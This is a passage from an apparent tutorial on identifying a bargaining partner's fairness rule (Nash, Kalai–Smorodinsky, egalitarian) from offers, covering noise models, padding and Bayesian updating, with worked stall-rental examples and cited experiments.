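The observer can expose several of these rivals by changing what the traders get if they disagree. If the baker in Game 1 could earn 20 elsewhere, so that the disagreement point is (20, 0), all three solutions give (40, 20), while equal division stays at (30, 30). As in the earlier example where the florist had a fallback, this change exposes a counterpart who ignores fallbacks but doesn't separate the three solutions.

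A larger fallback also separates deal-me-out from equal division, and a fallback in Game 2 separates more rules still.

| Rule | Game 1, disagreement (20, 0) | Game 1, disagreement (40, 0) | Game 2, disagreement (24, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (40, 20) | (50, 10) | (42, 9) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (40, 20) | (50, 10) | (42, 9) |
| Egalitarian | (40, 20) | (50, 10) | (36, 12) |
| Half the hours each | (30, 30) | (30, 30) | (30, 15) |
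| Deal-me-out | (30, 30) | (40, 20) | (24, 18) |
| Equal division | (30, 30) | (30, 30) | (20, 20) |
| Utilitarian | no single prediction | no single prediction | (60, 0) |

In the last column, the baker can gain at most 36, by taking all the hours, and the florist at most 18, by taking all the hours that the baker's fallback allows. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give each trader half of their maximum gain, 18 for the baker and 9 for the florist. The egalitarian solution gives each of them a gain of 12. Equal division would leave the baker with 20, less than he could earn elsewhere, so deal-me-out raises him to 24 and leaves the florist 18. Only the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions still coincide, and Game 3 can separate them. The florist can demand equal division in the last column's game, but a baker who cares only about money will refuse.

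This reasoning assumes that the counterpart treats the baker's fallback as the disagreement point. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, argue that economists have often done this naively. In their strategic analysis, an outside option does not change the deal unless a bargainer would otherwise leave and take it. A florist who reasons this way but otherwise follows the Nash solution would stay at (30, 15) in the last game, because the baker's 30 exceeds the 24 he could earn elsewhere. Her demand would be the same as if she simply halved the hours out of habit. The observer therefore needs to make clear whether the baker receives his fallback whenever talks fail or only if he walks out to claim it.

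Fallbacks can also weaken a game that works well without them. If the baker has a fallback of 20 in Game 3, the best attainable gains change from 60 and 30 to 40 and 30, which are much closer to equal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution then gives about (43, 17) and the other two give (40, 20), so the difference between them shrinks from ten hours to about three. It is simpler to separate the three solutions with fallbacks at zero and use a different game to look for rivals.

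### When nobody can offer the predicted agreement

These predictions assume that the traders can divide the hours as finely as they like. Suppose the council rents the stall only in 10-hour shifts. Games 1, 2, 3 and 5 still work, because every agreement the table lists for them gives each trader a multiple of 10 hours. Game 4 does not, because the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the florist 24 hours.

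She could come close with 20 or 30 hours. At 20 hours, the baker gets two thirds of his best payoff and the florist gets half of hers. At 30 hours, the baker gets half and the florist gets three quarters. If the florist wants to make the smaller fraction as large as possible, the options are tied, because that fraction is one half in both cases. If she breaks the tie by comparing the larger fractions, she claims 30 hours, as she would under the Nash solution, and the game no longer separates the two solutions.

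If the hours come in twelve-hour shifts, the florist can claim 24 or 36 hours but not 30, and the product of gains is 432 either way. A florist who follows the Nash solution might choose either, and if she chooses 24, she looks like she follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

*An axiomatization of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* (Tanaka and Nagahisa, 2002) extends that solution to problems with finitely many agreements, so a counterpart who follows it can still have a well-defined aim. But the observer has to decide which version of each solution to test before seeing any offers, because otherwise he can choose the version that fits them.

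Traders who meet every month can avoid the difficulty by taking turns. With 10-hour shifts, the florist can average 24 hours a month by getting 20 hours in three months and 30 in two. The observer then has to treat the five months as one offer, because the two 30-hour months on their own would suggest the Nash solution.

Some goods don't allow even that. Galeotti and colleagues describe two siblings who inherit two indivisible objects and both prefer the same one. If neither can afford to compensate the other, they can take one object each or sell both and split the proceeds, which may leave both worse off than if each had kept an object. The siblings have only three possible agreements, so none of the five games has a close equivalent here.

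Galeotti and colleagues had pairs of people choose between two or three fixed contracts, each specifying a payment to both players. When two unequal contracts favoured different players, many pairs played rock-paper-scissors to choose between them, in effect creating the lottery that bargaining theory assumes. Pairs almost never did this when they had only one equal and one unequal contract to choose from. An observer therefore shouldn't assume that a counterpart would consider a lottery just because one is possible.

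Fixed contracts also make it harder to interpret a change of mind. Nydegger and Owen imagine two diners who must order the same dish to get a discount. They choose steak over roast beef, then learn that shrimp is also available. If one diner ranks the dishes steak, roast beef, shrimp and the other ranks them in reverse, roast beef becomes the natural compromise, even though they don't order the shrimp. Galeotti and colleagues found the same effect with money. In most of their comparisons, more pairs chose the equal contract when it had an unequal alternative on each side than on only one.

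This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, so it counts against the Nash solution. It is weaker evidence for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, because with only three contracts, a preference for middle options would lead to the same choice. In Game 3, the observer can tell the two apart by how far the counterpart moves. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the florist 20 hours, while the middle of the range that the limit leaves her is 15.

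## Turning a solution into a probability for each offer

In Game 4, the florist earns half as much per hour as the baker and the council limits her to 40 hours. She should demand 15 under the Nash solution, 12 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and 20 under the egalitarian one. Suppose she demands 17. None of the solutions prescribes that, but she may still be following one of them, because people round, miscalculate and leave room to haggle. To learn anything from her demand, an observer has to estimate how often a follower of each solution would demand 17.

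### A bell curve around the prescribed demand

The simplest assumption is that errors follow a bell curve that peaks at the prescribed demand, m, and stops at the lowest and highest demands the florist could make. The probability of a demand x is then proportional to

exp(−(x − m)² / (2σ²))

where σ sets the typical size of an error. Dividing by the total over all possible demands makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the calculations below, the florist demands a whole number from 0 to 20 in Game 4, and σ is 2.5, so she misses the prescribed demand by about 2 on average.

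The limits on what the florist can demand can change which solution a demand supports. A demand of 17 is closer to the Nash solution's 15 than to the egalitarian solution's 20, but it supports the egalitarian solution more. An egalitarian florist makes this demand 13.4% of the time, and one who follows the Nash solution makes it 11.7% of the time. This is because the egalitarian florist can't demand more than 20, so all her errors fall below it. If she could also err upwards, she would demand 17 only 7.8% of the time.

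This assumes that she never considers an impossible demand. She might instead think of asking for 22, notice the limit and settle for 20. In that case she would demand 20 about 58% of the time and 17 only 7.8% of the time, and a demand of 17 would favour the Nash solution again. The observer has to choose between these assumptions whenever a solution prescribes a demand at or near a limit.

### Scoring every agreement

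A bell curve takes no account of what an error costs anyone. The logit rule, a common model of imperfect choice, gives every agreement a score for how well it satisfies the counterpart's solution and makes better-scoring agreements exponentially more likely:

P(x) = exp(λ·S(x)) / (sum of exp(λ·S(y)) over all possible demands y)

Here S(x) is the score of the agreement that the florist proposes when she demands x, and λ is her precision. If λ is zero, she picks her demand at random. As λ grows, she chooses the best-scoring agreement more reliably. In the scores below, g1 and g2 are the parties' gains, and m1 and m2 are their best attainable gains.

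| Solution | Score |
|---|---|
| Nash | log(g1·g2) |
| Egalitarian | the smaller of g1 and g2 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | the smaller of g1/m1 and g2/m2 |

The Nash score is highest where the product of gains is highest. Along the frontier, one party's gain can rise only if the other's falls, so the smaller gain is largest where the two are equal. This is why the other two scores peak at their solutions. The egalitarian score has ties if equal gains would waste hours, as when the council capped the baker at 10 hours.

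The Kalai–Smorodinsky score of an agreement depends on each side's best possible payoff, so a limit on hours can change it. In Game 2, which has no limit, (36, 12) gives the baker 60% of his best payoff and the florist 40% of hers, for a score of 0.4. In Game 4, the limit cuts the florist's best payoff from 30 to 20, so her 12 is now 60% of it and the score rises to 0.6. The agreement (30, 15) scores 0.5 in both games. The other two scores use only the gains in the agreement, so the limit doesn't affect them.

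This gives the observer another way to test independence of irrelevant alternatives. As Hwang, Lim and colleagues note in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, the ratio between two options' probabilities under the logit rule doesn't depend on any third option. So if the florist follows the Nash or egalitarian solution, the limit doesn't change the odds that she demands 12 rather than 15. If she follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution with a λ of 12, the limit raises those odds from 0.3 to 3.3.

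### Fitting the noise

The observer can't use the same λ for all three solutions, because their scores are in different units. With a λ of 1 in Game 4, an egalitarian florist would be 148 times as likely to demand 20 as 15, while a florist who follows the Nash solution would choose almost at random, being only 1.125 times as likely to demand 15 as 20. For followers of all three solutions to miss by about 2 on average, as in the bell curve example, λ has to be about 16 for Nash, 12 for Kalai–Smorodinsky and 0.4 for egalitarian. The egalitarian value also depends on the currency unit, and would be 0.04 if payoffs were in euros rather than tens of euros.

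With these values, the two noise models give the following probabilities for four of the florist's possible demands in Game 4.

| Demand | Bell curve: Nash | Bell curve: Kalai–Smorodinsky | Bell curve: egalitarian | Logit: Nash | Logit: Kalai–Smorodinsky | Logit: egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.9% | 16.0% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 24.0% | 1.3% |
| 15 | 16.2% | 7.8% | 3.7% | 15.6% | 7.2% | 4.5% |
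| 17 | 11.7% | 2.2% | 13.4% | 11.7% | 3.2% | 9.9% |
| 20 | 2.2% | 0.1% | 27.5% | 2.4% | 1.0% | 33.0% |

An offer of 17 slightly favours the egalitarian solution under the bell curve and the Nash solution under the logit rule. The observer should therefore treat it as almost no evidence for one over the other, though it counts against Kalai–Smorodinsky in both models.

The bell curve and the logit rule also differ in how strongly a large error counts against a solution. With the bell curve, a demand of 12 is 48 times as likely under the Nash solution as under the egalitarian one, but with the logit rule it is only 6 times as likely. The bell curve makes large errors so rare that one careless demand could outweigh many careful ones. One remedy is to assume that the florist occasionally makes a random demand. If she does so 5% of the time, the bell curve's ratio falls from 48 to about 20. This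 assumption also prevents a single demand that leaves the baker nothing from permanently ruling out the Nash solution, since the Nash score alone gives such a demand a probability of zero.

The logit rule can also mislead an observer in games where two solutions agree. In Game 2, both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions prescribe 15, but the Nash score has a rounded peak there and the Kalai–Smorodinsky score has a sharp one. With the same values of λ, a demand of exactly 15 is about 1.28 times as likely under Kalai–Smorodinsky, and ten such demands would favour it by about 12 to 1. This apparent evidence comes entirely from the assumed shape of the errors. A bell curve with the same σ for every solution avoids the problem.

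The observer can fit the noise by choosing the σ or λ that makes the counterpart's past offers most probable. With only a few offers, this fit can be misleading, because a low enough λ makes any offer look reasonable under any solution. Game 1 helps because all three solutions prescribe 30 there, so the scatter of the florist's demands shows how variable she is, whichever solution she follows. The observer can then fit each solution's λ to that scatter before looking at her demands in other games.

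### How people's errors look in the laboratory

Hwang and colleagues studied errors in an experiment with 100 participants in Hong Kong. In each session, two groups of ten repeatedly chose among five possible contracts for 200 rounds. In every round, the experimenters paired each participant with someone from the other group, and both earned money only if they chose the same contract. Participants could see what the other group had chosen in the previous round, so the experimenters could work out each person's most profitable choice and count departures from it.

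Participants made the most profitable choice more than 90% of the time. Hwang and colleagues classified 844 of the other 1,012 choices as attempts to get more, because those choices would have paid the participant more if the other side had gone along. This counts against any noise model in which people ask for too little as often as too much. Participants also departed from their most profitable choice more often when it was worth less to them, which supports the logit rule's assumption that costly errors are rarer. But these participants didn't know the other group's payoffs, so they couldn't have been aiming for any of the three solutions. People may depart from a fair choice differently than from a profitable one.

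Errors can also move the average demand. In an experiment at the University of Virginia, 144 students bargained in pairs over 10 dollars. The second student could refuse the first student's proposal and propose a split of 9 dollars instead. If that failed too, a die roll decided who got the 9 dollars, and each student paid 2 dollars. The first student's chance of winning the roll was 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. Perfectly rational and selfish students would first demand 1, 3, 5 and 7 dollars respectively. A logit model fitted to the second half of the experiment predicted average first demands of 4.77, 5.59, 6.80 and 8.05 dollars. The students' demands were somewhat lower than predicted but showed the same pattern, and students with a 20% chance of winning exceeded the rational demand the most.

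In that model, each student also expects the other to make errors. The second student asks for less than the rational amount for fear of an irrational refusal, which makes it safer for the first student to demand more. Averaging many of these demands would therefore reduce the noise but still not give the rational demand. The students also became more consistent with practice, and the model's λ rose from 0.76 in the first five rounds to 1.11 in the last five. With two options worth a dollar apart, this raises the chance of choosing the better one from 68% to 75%. An observer who estimates the noise from a counterpart's early offers may therefore give her later ones too little weight.

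### What counts as an offer

The bargaining procedure affects what the observer can learn. In a one-shot ultimatum game, the florist proposes a full division and the baker can only accept or refuse it. Her proposal specifies both parties' payoffs, so the observer can use either noise model directly. But she may be generous only because she fears a refusal, in which case the proposal reflects her forecast of the baker's response as much as her own view of the right division.

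If both traders announce demands at the same time, the forecast matters even more. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) explain in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that any efficient pair of demands is an equilibrium of this game. A florist who expects the baker to claim 20 in Game 2 does best by claiming 20 herself, whatever she thinks is fair. If she has played him before, her demand may reflect only what he usually claims.

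Alternating offers give the observer more data, but the offers aren't independent. A florist who demands 20 four times in a row may have made one decision and repeated it. Each move is also partly a response to the last one, so the observer needs a model of how people concede.

Vetschera and Dias (2023), in *Confidence in bargaining processes and outcomes*, tested such a model on negotiation experiments at four universities. In the model, each party weighs what it would gain by holding out against the risk that talks break down. How long it holds out also depends on its confidence, meaning how close it expects the final deal to be to its current offer. If both parties are equally confident, the one whose proposal has the smaller product of gains concedes next, and under standard assumptions about their preferences the process ends at the Nash solution. Otherwise, it ends at a weighted Nash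 solution that favours the more confident party.

The researchers couldn't observe confidence, but each concession sets a limit on it. Suppose that in Game 2 the florist proposes (20, 20) and the baker proposes (44, 8). The products are 400 and 352, so with equal confidence the baker should concede. If the florist concedes instead, the model implies that she has less than 0.8 times his confidence and will end up with less than about 13.3. If he concedes, it implies that she has more than 0.8 times his confidence and will end up with more than about 13.3. Several concessions narrow the range. Vetschera and Dias found that the model was largely compatible with how people exchanged offers, but that their final agreements were more balanced than it predicted. An observer who relied on the model would therefore sometimes be wrong to treat who conceded as evidence about the final agreement.

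In free-form talks, the parties choose when to make offers and can add arguments. In Gächter and Riedl (2003), *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, 45 pairs had 15 minutes to divide 2,050 points this way. The better performer in an earlier quiz had earned a claim to 1,660 points and the other a claim to 830, more than the total available. Before the talks, each participant also stated privately what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. The opening offers reflected both the earned claims and strategic considerations. An observer who sees only the offers, without the private statements, can't separate the two as easily. Ten offers from a counterpart in one negotiation also don't provide ten times as much evidence as one offer.

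### Acceptances and refusals

An acceptance shows only that an offer met the florist's threshold, the least she would take, and a refusal shows only that it didn't. If she judges offers with the same kind of bell-curve error as before, the probability that she accepts an offer worth y to her is

P(accept) = Φ((y − t)/σ)

where t is her threshold and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. The probability of a refusal is 1 minus this.

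Suppose the baker offers her 17 in Game 4 and her threshold is exactly what her solution prescribes. With a σ of 2.5, she accepts 98% of the time under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, 79% under the Nash solution and 12% under the egalitarian one. An acceptance is therefore strong evidence against the egalitarian solution but does little to distinguish the other two. If the baker had offered 5, she would almost certainly have refused under all three, and he would have learned almost nothing. The most useful offers fall between the thresholds he wants to tell apart.

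Many people accept less than they consider fair, because refusing costs them money. Suppose the florist's threshold is only 80% of what her solution prescribes, so it is 12 under the Nash solution and 16 under the egalitarian one. Accepting 17 then favours the Nash solution by only about 1.5 to 1, down from 7 to 1, while refusing it favours the egalitarian solution by about 15 to 1, up from 4 to 1. A refusal that ends the talks is generally more informative than an acceptance, because she gives up money to make it. If she can refuse and then make a counteroffer, her refusal may be only a haggling tactic.

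Automated negotiators have used similar reasoning for decades. *Bayesian learning in negotiation* (Zeng and Sycara, 1998) describes Bazaar, a model in which a program updates its beliefs about the other party after each offer. Those beliefs can include the other party's reservation price, the worst price it would accept. A reservation price usually applies to one deal, but a bargaining solution predicts a different threshold in every game, so an observer trying to identify the solution can combine acceptances and refusals from many games.

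### Padding

The noise models so far assume the florist aims for what her solution prescribes, but many negotiators open with a higher demand and expect to concede. This extra amount, called padding here, can make one solution look exactly like another. In Game 2, a florist who follows the Nash solution and pads by 5 demands 20, the same as an egalitarian who doesn't pad. Collecting more demands from the same game won't distinguish the two, because the padding is in all of them.

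The observer can separate padding from the solution a person follows by watching that person in both roles. Suppose a second stall becomes available outside a concert hall, where flowers earn 10 euros an hour and bread earns 5. The florist is now player 1. If she follows the Nash solution and pads each demand by 5, she demands 35 at the new stall and 20 at the old one. If she is egalitarian, she demands the same amount at both. When the observer subtracts one demand from the other, the padding cancels out, leaving 15 for Nash and 0 for egalitarian. Once he knows the solution, he can find the padding by subtracting what the solution prescribes from each demand.

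The same method separates all three solutions in Game 4.

| Solution | Demand as player 1 | Demand as player 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 36 | 12 | 24 |
| Egalitarian | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The limit of 20 on player 2's payoff causes a small problem. An egalitarian who pads by 5 demands 25 as player 1 but can't demand more than 20 as player 2, so the difference between the two demands is 5 instead of 0. Game 2 has no such limit, so it is safer if the observer is only worried about confusing Nash with egalitarian.

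Subtracting the demands also combines their errors, so a σ of 2.5 for each demand gives a typical error of about 3.5 in the difference. But the gap between Nash and egalitarian in Game 2 grows from 5 to 15, so the observer can tell the two solutions apart much more easily than he could from one demand, even if he knew the florist never padded.

All this assumes that the padding is constant. If the florist instead asks for a third more than her solution prescribes, the observer should divide the two demands rather than subtract them. In Game 2, her demand as player 1 divided by her demand as player 2 is then 2 if she follows the Nash solution and 1 if she follows the egalitarian solution. The observer can use Game 1 to tell which kind of padding she uses. A follower of the Nash solution who demands 20 as player 2 in Game 2 would demand 35 in Game 1 if she always adds 5, and 40 if she always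 adds a third.

Padding that depends on the role is harder to correct for. In the Virginia experiment, students in weak positions exceeded the rational demand by more than students in strong ones. If a florist who follows the Nash solution pads by 8 as player 2 and by 2 as player 1, the difference in Game 2 is 9, only slightly closer to 15 than to 0.

### Selfish offers that match the Nash solution

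Selfish bargainers who take turns making offers approach the Nash solution as they become more patient, so a counterpart's offers can match that solution even if she doesn't care about fairness. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) showed this both for parties who dislike delay and for parties who instead face a small risk of breakdown after each refusal.

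The reason is easiest to see in the version with delay. Suppose each round of delay multiplies both traders' payoffs by δ, a number slightly below 1. In equilibrium, each trader offers the other exactly what the other would get by refusing and making the next proposal. If the baker would get u1 from his own proposal next round, the florist offers him δ·u1 now. If she would get v2 from her own proposal next round, he offers her δ·v2. The product of payoffs is then δ·u1·v2 for both proposals, so they lie on either side of the point on the frontier where the product is largest, which is the Nash solution. As δ approaches 1, the proposals move closer together and converge on that point.

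In Game 2, a selfish florist therefore demands 30/(1 + δ) when she makes the first offer. If δ is 0.9, she demands 15.8, and the observer could easily take her for a sincere follower of the Nash solution. If δ is 0.5, she demands exactly 20 and looks egalitarian. Watching her in both roles would show that she isn't, because as player 1 she would demand 40. At this δ, the advantage of making the first offer raises her demand by a third, as padding would. Her responses would also reveal that she is selfish, since she would accept as little as 10 when the baker makes the first offer.

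Unequal patience can produce the same confusion. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein show that if one party loses less from delay than the other, the agreement approaches a weighted Nash solution that favours the more patient party as offers become more frequent. If the florist's payoffs shrink at half the rate of the baker's, the agreement in Game 2 approaches (20, 20). Binmore and colleagues warn that this kind of theory has little bearing on what makes an agreement just.

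Solutions other than Nash's can also arise this way. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe a game designed by Hervé Moulin in which the players first bid for the right to make the opening proposal, and self-interested play leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. They doubt that such an auction counts as bargaining in the usual sense. Hwang and colleagues modelled large populations whose members usually make their most profitable choice but occasionally err. In the long run, such a population settles near the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution if every error is equally likely, near the Nash solution if people err only by asking for more, and near the egalitarian solution if they err only by asking for more and do so less often the more they stand to lose by it.

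Experiments on fairness face the same difficulty. Gantner and Oexl (2023) point out that when bargainers respect what others have contributed, it isn't clear whether they want to reward the contribution or lack the power to ignore it. In the stall example, the observer can test this by changing the cost of delay, for instance by making the baker pay a fee for every day without a deal. The fee gives a selfish florist a reason to demand more, but not a florist who believes in the Nash solution, provided she doesn't count it as part of what the baker gets if they fail to agree.

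## Updating beliefs about the solution after each offer

A noise model gives the probability of an offer if the florist follows a particular solution. The observer wants the reverse, which is the probability that she follows each solution given what she has offered. Bayes' rule gets him from one to the other:

P(solution | offers) = P(solution) · P(offers | solution) / (sum of P(s) · P(offers | s) over all three solutions s)

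P(solution) is the prior, his probability for the solution before he sees any offers. P(offers | solution) is the likelihood, and the result is the posterior. He can apply the rule one offer at a time:

1. Give each solution a prior probability.
2. When the florist makes an offer, compute its likelihood under each solution.
3. Multiply each solution's probability by its likelihood.
4. Divide the three products by their total, so that they add up to 1.
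5. Use the results as the priors for her next offer.

The order of the offers doesn't matter, because the product is the same in any order. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) works through the simplest case, with two candidates and two possible signals, where the posterior depends only on how many signals of each kind have arrived. A solution with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the florist does, so the observer should rule one out only if he is certain she doesn't follow it. Multiplying assumes that her errors are independent, so each offer in the example below comes from a separate negotiation.

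### Three offers from the florist

Suppose the florist, as player 2, demands 27 in Game 3, 19 in Game 2 and 18 in Game 5. The Nash solution prescribes 30, 15 and 15 for these games, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution 20, 15 and 20, and the egalitarian solution 30, 20 and 20. The observer starts with equal priors and assumes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5.

| Demand | Likelihood: Nash | Likelihood: Kalai–Smorodinsky | Likelihood: egalitarian | Posterior: Nash | Posterior: Kalai–Smorodinsky | Posterior: egalitarian |
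|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 in Game 3 | 6.7% | 3.0% | 6.7% | 41% | 18% | 41% |
| 19 in Game 2 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 7.8% | 36% | 16% | 48% |
| 18 in Game 5 | 6.7% | 7.4% | 7.4% | 33% | 17% | 50% |

The egalitarian solution is the most likely, but only as likely as the other two combined. If the observer assumes a σ of 2 instead, the same three demands give probabilities of about 8% for Nash, 0.1% for Kalai–Smorodinsky and 92% for egalitarian.

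The florist did nothing differently in the second calculation. The squared distances between her demands and the prescribed ones add up to 34 for Nash, 69 for Kalai–Smorodinsky and 14 for egalitarian. With equal priors, the odds of egalitarian over Nash are therefore

exp((34 − 14) / (2σ²)) = exp(10/σ²)

which is 1.5 when σ is 5 and 12 when σ is 2. The offers determine which solution leads, but the assumed noise determines how confident the observer is. An observer who reports 92% without saying where his σ came from has mostly reported an assumption.

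The bell curve in these calculations extends past 30, the most the florist can demand in any of the three games. If the curve stops at 30 and σ is 5, the posterior is about 35% Nash, 10% Kalai–Smorodinsky and 55% egalitarian.

### Maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood is a simpler method that ignores the priors and picks the solution under which the offers are most probable. If the errors follow the same bell curve under every solution, this is the solution with the smallest sum of squared errors, which here is the egalitarian solution at any σ. When the priors are equal, the solution that maximum likelihood picks also has the highest posterior.

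The two methods can disagree when the priors are unequal. Suppose the observer has reason to think 60% of traders follow the Nash solution and 20% follow each of the others. With a σ of 5, the florist's three demands then give posterior probabilities of 60% for Nash, 10% for Kalai–Smorodinsky and 30% for egalitarian, while maximum likelihood still selects egalitarian. With a σ of 2, the evidence outweighs the prior, and the posterior probability of the egalitarian solution is 80%.

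Maximum likelihood also discards every solution except the best-fitting one, which can affect the choice of the next offer. Suppose the baker has to make one final offer in Game 2, and the florist will refuse anything below what her solution prescribes. Offering 20 leaves him 20 for certain. Offering 15 leaves him 30, but only if she isn't egalitarian. With equal priors and a σ of 5, she accepts 15 half the time, which gives him 15 on average, so he should offer 20. With the unequal priors, she accepts it 70% of the time, which gives him 21 on average, so he should offer 15.

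*Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) models a player who combines the two methods in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The player estimates how likely the opponent is to cooperate in each situation. It starts with a uniform prior and uses each round's posterior as the next round's prior. It then copies the single most probable strategy, which is also the maximum-likelihood strategy because the prior is uniform. A baker who did the same would treat the florist as egalitarian whether the posterior probability of that was 50% or 92%.

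### Learning the noise along with the solution

The observer can treat each combination of a solution and a σ as a separate candidate and update them all together, so he doesn't have to choose σ in advance. With two possible values of σ, there are six candidates. If he starts with equal priors, the florist's three demands give the following posterior.

| σ | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Total |
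|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | under 1% | 61% | 66% |
| 5 | 11% | 6% | 17% | 34% |
| Total | 16% | 6% | 78% | 100% |

The bottom row gives his belief about the solution, now averaged over his uncertainty about the noise. When σ is fixed, the factor 1/σ in the height of the bell curve cancels out, but here he has to include it. Otherwise, larger values of σ would always seem to fit the offers better.

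He can also allow for every possible σ. If he gives the same prior weight to each doubling of σ, the posterior of each solution is proportional to S^(−n/2), where S is that solution's sum of squared errors and n is the number of offers. For the florist, the posteriors are 19% Nash, 7% Kalai–Smorodinsky and 74% egalitarian. Offers from Game 1 would narrow the range of σ further.

The logit rule needs more care because its precision depends on the units of the score. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026), simulated agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and jointly infer, among other things, their opponent's precision and the weight it puts on the other player's payoff. An agent could put separate weights on its own payoff and the other's, but multiplying both weights by the same number would change its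 choices exactly as multiplying its precision by that number would, so only the ratio of the weights can be identified separately from the precision. For the same reason, an observer of the florist should fix the scale of each solution's score before he compares the fitted precisions.

### Priors from past partners

If the baker has dealt with many traders, he can estimate how common each solution is and use those shares as priors for the next trader. The estimates can be badly biased if he assigns each past partner to the closest solution and counts. Suppose 80% of traders follow the Nash solution and 20% are egalitarian, and each makes one demand in Game 2 with a σ of 5. Demands above 17.5 are closer to the egalitarian 20 than to Nash's 15. About 31% of the Nash followers exceed 17.5 by mistake, so the baker would count 39% of traders as egalitarian, almost twice the true share.

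A mixture model avoids this by never assigning anyone to a single solution. It treats each partner's offers as having come from one of the three solutions, with unknown shares, so their probability is

(Nash share) · L(Nash) + (Kalai–Smorodinsky share) · L(Kalai–Smorodinsky) + (egalitarian share) · L(egalitarian)

where L is the likelihood of that partner's offers under each solution. The baker looks for the shares that make everyone's offers most probable. He can start with equal shares, compute each partner's posterior, average these posteriors to get new shares, and repeat until the shares stop changing.

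*The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (Cappelen, Hole and colleagues, 2007) used a mixture model to study what people consider fair. The experimenters gave 96 business students in Norway 300 kroner each, about 50 dollars, to invest. Chance determined whether a student's investments doubled or quadrupled. Each student could invest up to 200 kroner in each of two games with different partners, and both players then proposed how to divide the pair's total income. The experimenters paid out one randomly chosen proposal from one of a student's two games.

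The researchers considered three ideals. Strict egalitarians think the income should be split equally. Libertarians think each person should keep what they produced. Liberal egalitarians think people should be responsible for their investment but not for their luck, so they divide the income in proportion to investment. The design included the equivalent of separating games. When partners had the same rate of return but invested different amounts, only the strict egalitarian division differed from the other two. When they invested the same amount at different rates, only the libertarian division differed. When the amounts and rates were both the same, all three ideals gave an equal split.

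The students also wanted money, so the researchers had to separate selfishness from fairness. In their model, a student whose ideal gives them m out of a total income X aims to take

m + γ·X/β

where γ is the weight on money and β the weight on fairness. The second term works like padding that grows with the amount at stake. The model then adds logit noise and estimates the noise, the distribution of β and the shares of the three ideals together.

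The estimated shares were 43.5% strict egalitarian, 38.1% liberal egalitarian and 18.4% libertarian, with standard errors of 7 to 9 percentage points. Refitting the model with any one ideal removed made the students' proposals at least 500,000 times less probable, so all three seem to be needed. The researchers also checked whether students switched to whichever ideal paid them best. Switching would have justified raising their own share from 50% to 59% on average when the ideals disagreed, but students asked for 73% when the ideals disagreed and 71% when they agreed, a difference small enough to be chance.

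Cappelen and colleagues didn't classify individual students. They note that 75 of the 96 offered less than any of the three ideals required, and with about two proposals from each student, a selfish strict egalitarian could look much like a selfish libertarian. The baker may likewise have a good estimate of how common each solution is among traders but little idea which one the florist follows. He also can't use the share of students holding each ideal as his priors, because the students divided earned income without bargaining, and their ideals aren't the three bargaining solutions.

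### Type-based inference

Researchers who build artificial agents use the same method, which they call type-based inference, to deal with unfamiliar partners. A type is a complete description of how a partner might behave, such as a bargaining solution combined with a noise model. It can be any program that takes the history of the interaction and gives a probability for each possible next action. The 2017 survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* traces the idea to game theorists in the 1960s. The method's main advantage is speed, since an agent whose list includes the right type, or a similar one, can often find it after a few observations.

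*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) shows that if the partner's type is fixed and has a positive prior, an agent that multiplies likelihoods will eventually predict the partner's actions correctly, but may never learn the type. In one example, two types cooperate until the agent defects, after which one has a 10% chance of turning permanently hostile and the other a 50% chance. Once the partner has turned hostile, both types behave the same way, so the agent learns nothing more about which one it faces. A baker who only ever played Game 1 would be in the same position.

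The guarantee fails if the partner changes type. Suppose one type always chooses A, another always chooses B, and the partner switches between them. Once the partner has chosen both A and B, both types have a likelihood of zero. Albrecht and colleagues consider adding likelihoods instead of multiplying them, which handles this case but can go wrong when the partner's type is fixed. If the partner always chooses A, and the alternative type picks A or B at random, adding gives the correct type only two thirds of the probability, however long the agent watches.

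They also tested the effect of priors in 78 simple games, using ten different ways to set them. The agent considered ten possible types for its partner, always including the true one. It often identified the true type within three to five rounds, and usually within 20. Even so, the priors sometimes had a lasting effect on its payoffs, because they influenced its first few actions and the partner adapted to those. Similarly, a baker who starts out convinced that the florist follows the Nash solution may correct his belief quickly, but she may already have adapted to his opening offers.

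Priors can matter even more when both sides are learning. The survey describes game theory results in which players with different priors settle into strategies that are sensible given their own beliefs but aren't a Nash equilibrium, so at least one player could do better by changing strategy.

### When the true solution is not on the list

All of this assumes that the florist follows one of the candidate solutions. Suppose she instead follows the equal-loss solution, which equalises the traders' shortfalls from their best payoffs. She then demands 15 in Game 3, 10 in Game 2 and 20 in Game 5. The squared errors total 275 for Nash, 50 for Kalai–Smorodinsky and 325 for egalitarian. With equal priors and a σ of 5, these three demands give the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution a posterior of 98.5%, even though she does not follow it. Learning the noise too lowers this only to 88%.

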